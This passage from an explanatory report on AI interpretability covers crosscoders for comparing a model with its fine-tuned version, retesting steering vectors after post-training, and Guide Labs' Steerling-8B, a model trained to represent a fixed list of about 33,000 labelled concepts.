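*Atlas-Alignment* gives a rough comparison of three versions of Llama. At layer 19, the rotation from Gemma had an average precision of 0.49 for both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, and 0.47 for the version trained on R1's outputs. Further training evidently left the general arrangement of concepts recognisable. But Puri and colleagues fitted a new map for each version, so these scores don't show how far any particular concept moved. Applying the base model's map to the other two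 versions would test this directly.

A crosscoder can look for the differences themselves. Instead of learning one dictionary for several layers, it learns one for the same layer in both models, and each feature gets two vectors:

original activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + f₃d′₃ + …

Both sums use the same strengths f. If d₁ and d′₁ are nearly equal, the concept is unchanged. If d₂ is close to zero and d′₂ is long, fine-tuning may have added the feature, but the penalty that keeps features sparse can also shrink a weak vector to zero. Crosscoders depend on the random seed and the dictionary size just as SAEs do.

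A vector can also stay the same while its effect changes. Berg and Kaiser found that OLMo's valence vector hardly changed during post-training, even as its influence on the model's choices grew. So after fine-tuning, an atlas's maintainers should first repeat the steering and ablation tests, even if the vectors look identical, starting with the concepts that matter most for safety.

### Training a model around a list of concepts

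All of these methods look for concepts after training. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead trained a model to represent a fixed list of concepts chosen in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked words rather than only to predict the next one.

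The list came from a labelling system also called Atlas. It produced hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, then merged tags with similar meanings into just over 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs used these concepts to train an annotator, a model that labels any passage of text, and ran it on more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. Steerling learned to predict these labels as well as the missing words.

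The concepts sit between the main network and the unembedding matrix, and the model's final activation is a sum of three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from the list, and the model learns the unknown ones without labels, as directions that capture what the list leaves out. Each logit therefore splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. Anyone can strengthen or remove a known concept by changing its contribution, without first searching for a vector.

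How much this explains depends on the size of each part. Suppose the logit for "guilty" is 10, with 5 from known concepts such as criminal law, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. Then 90 percent of the logit comes from concepts, but only 50 percent comes from concepts with names. Guide Labs reports that larger training runs shift more of the prediction from the remainder to concepts. For an atlas, the share from known concepts matters more.

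The concept layer appears to reduce capability only modestly. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The layer takes up 4 percent of the parameters. In smaller training runs spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, adding it made models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. These are the developer's own figures, and they come from models far smaller than the leading ones. The steady gap is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much capability a model a hundred times larger would lose.

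The exact split also covers only the last step of the computation. It shows that criminal law contributed to "guilty", but the network that computed how relevant criminal law was is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. Steerling can also reproduce the annotator's mistakes, because it learned from the annotator's labels. If the annotator often tagged sarcasm as praise, the concept called "praise" would include sarcasm.

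The approach would make an atlas easier to carry forward, because a successor trained on the same labels would have the same 33,000 named concepts in a known place, and nobody would need to align the two models. Researchers would still have to measure each concept's effects again, and to add a concept they would have to label the data for it and train the model on those labels. The approach can't help with models that are already in use or whose developers choose not to adopt it.
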